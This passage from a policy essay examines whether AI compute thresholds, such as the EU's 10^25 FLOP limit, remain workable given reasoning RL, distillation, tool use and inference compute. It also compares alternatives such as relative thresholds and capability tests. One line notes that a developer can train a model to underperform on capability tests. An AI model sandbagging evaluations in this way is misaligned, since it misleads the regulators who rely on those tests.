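- Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14 per cent in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model.
- Measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would burden many companies that had only made small changes.

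They would allow for later improvements when setting the threshold, by considering what finished systems can do and perhaps adding a roughly tenfold safety margin.

Post-training is no longer always a small share of total compute, given the budgets that DeepSeek and Cursor have reported. The burden of tracing compute is still a good reason to leave out ordinary fine-tuning, where tracing takes the most effort and changes the total least. A sensible compromise would be to count large post-training stages, whoever runs them, and ignore small ones.

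None of this solves the problem of decentralised training, which may leave even pre-training without a single record. The hardware-based method that Erben and colleagues prefer doesn't help, because it requires the developer to control the chips.

### Whether a rough filter is good enough

Hooker also doubts that compute is a good guide to ability, even when it is counted carefully. Aya 23 8B, released in 2024, easily outperformed the older BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. FLOP counts also can't be used to distinguish a model with safety training from an otherwise identical one without it. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers make the related objection that a FLOP of reasoning training can add much more ability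 than a FLOP of pre-training.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this, which is why Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

Under EU law, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Erben and colleagues answer Hooker's point about small models by citing the Commission's power, which lets the EU cover such models without lowering the threshold.

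The weakness of this answer is that the Commission has to find such models itself. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market since August 2026. That gives designation more force, but the AI Office's small staff can't examine every capable model with a low compute total.

Reasoning RL has weakened another of Heim and Koessler's replies. In 2024 they expected that improvements after pre-training would be unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of larger ones. They thought such methods would improve all models without greatly changing their ranking, partly because some methods work better on large models. That now looks too confident for problems with checkable answers, because R1-Zero gained so much from less than 1 per cent more compute. The ranking may still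 hold among models with similar post-training, since a stronger base model can raise the performance reachable through reinforcement learning. It is much less reliable when only one model has had extensive reasoning RL.

Compute thresholds would be least useful if developers kept reusing existing base models and improving them with post-training that uses little compute, because abilities could then advance while total compute stayed nearly the same. Erben and colleagues write that this would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely", but in 2025 they saw no sign of it, because training compute was still growing quickly. That growth is weak evidence against the problem, since the largest runs can keep growing while smaller models catch up. R1-Zero comes much closer to this scenario than Composer 2.5, which is not an example because Cursor trained the reused base model with a great deal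 of compute that a full count would include.

### Work outside pre-training and post-training

The joint article's second objection is that many rules overlook distillation, synthetic data and reward models. EU rules partly address this by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to run a teacher model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The compute left out for distillation can be large and important, since a student model may get most of its ability from a teacher trained with thirty times as much compute.

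Even with a fuller count, there is no accepted way to assign the student a share of the teacher's training compute. The filter argument helps if the teacher is itself above the threshold and on the EU market, but not if the developer keeps the teacher for internal use or the student learned from several models that were each below the threshold. In the first case, the teacher's provider has already had to assess a model with similar or greater abilities.

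### Compute used after release

A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. The joint article's third objection concerns tools and the software around a model. Its examples are Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude access to external tools for programming, and OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without. Hooker adds search over outside documents, longer inputs and "best-of-n" sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the system selects one.

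Compute used to answer users' requests doesn't belong in a training total, because it doesn't change the model's parameters or produce anything for it to learn from. Most of it also happens after the provider has to report, on hardware that may belong to many customers. Whether an operation counts can depend on how its output is used. Generating a hundred attempts at a problem counts as training compute if the developer trains on them, but not if a user only wants the best one.

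Adding up all the compute a model uses after release would be misleading, because the total would mostly measure the model's popularity. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes the example model about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. At 100 million such answers a day, its use would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 50 days without making the model any more capable. However, a user who asks for 100 answers to one hard problem and picks the best may get a much better result using only 2 × 10^17 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the threshold. Compute per task would be more informative, but Pistillo and colleagues explain that developers rarely publish the necessary data and that its relation to ability is less well understood.

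Erben and colleagues reply that these techniques are adopted downstream and so fall outside thresholds aimed at model developers. That is a reasonable accounting rule, but it doesn't remove the risk. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could shift compute from training to use and get an equally capable system with a lower training total. Evaluators can allow for this by testing models with good tools and ample compute per task.

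### Which remedies need a full count

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Their median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the higher threshold would keep the number of covered models small only temporarily.

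The new limit could also exclude important models. Anthropic has said that most Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so many of them could fall below it. The example model would be below the limit by almost any count, but developers with models near 10^26 would face the same questions about rollouts and synthetic data.

Regulators could instead set a relative threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. Hooker prefers selecting the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures, and compares this to the EU's poverty line, which moves with median income.

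A threshold set relative to the largest model's training compute needs consistent counts from the largest developers. Suppose the threshold is 10% of that compute, and the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of it for reasoning RL. The threshold for other developers would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would fall to 2.5 × 10^25 if the largest model's developer reported only pre-training. Erben and colleagues also warn that a relative threshold would make it harder for developers to plan, and that leading companies could time their disclosures to change it.

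Effective compute adjusts a model's FLOP count for better methods. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP performs as well as an older design would with 4 × 10^25, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Calculating it requires a compute count and a performance test, and there is no agreed way to do it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

**Capability tests** need no compute records, and they can detect the effects of low-compute post-training, a strong teacher model or good tools. But Heim and Koessler list serious weaknesses, as do Pistillo and colleagues. Small changes in wording can alter the results, a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent, and a developer can train a model to underperform. Developers also can't test a model until it exists, so tests can't trigger precautions before training. Both groups therefore recommend testing as a second step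 after a compute threshold.

As with a FLOP limit, a cost limit for each model requires someone to decide which experiments and auxiliary models to include. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost threshold of $100 million. Erben and colleagues add that cost limits need frequent adjustment, since the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year.

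Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers suggest regulating whole organisations as another option. A threshold on a developer's total research and development compute would cover teacher models, synthetic data and failed runs without dividing their compute among individual models. It wouldn't identify which model needs testing, though, and it would miss a small company that used little compute to make an open model much more capable.

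| Remedy | Needs a full count for each model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed threshold | Only near the threshold | Misses more capable models with low compute |
| Relative threshold | Yes, for the largest models and those near the line | The limit moves with other developers' reports |
| Effective compute | Yes, as well as tests | No agreed method |
| Capability tests | No | Tests can miss abilities and come late |
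| Cost limit for each model | Yes, in money | Unclear which costs to include |
| Limit on a developer's total spending | No | Doesn't identify the risky model |

The most practical combination is a rough compute filter with a wide margin, followed by tests. If regulators required brief tests for models down to a tenth of the EU threshold, R1-Zero would be included at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 15 per cent error in its total wouldn't change that. Regulators would have many more models to test, so the tests for those below the main threshold would have to be cheap.

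### The EU's review of the 10^25 figure

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with technology. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a 2026 priority. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that meant a delay beyond 2026. The Commission uses those criteria to designate models below the threshold, so postponing that work would weaken the main answer to Hooker.

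In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The amendments to the Act that the EU adopted in July left the threshold unchanged.

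An update could reasonably raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, because models reach the same ability with less compute. The growing number of models and the AI Office's limited staff are reasons to raise it. The counting rule also affects which models exceed the threshold. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reasoning RL would exceed a threshold of 10^26 if all training compute counted, but not if only pre-training did.
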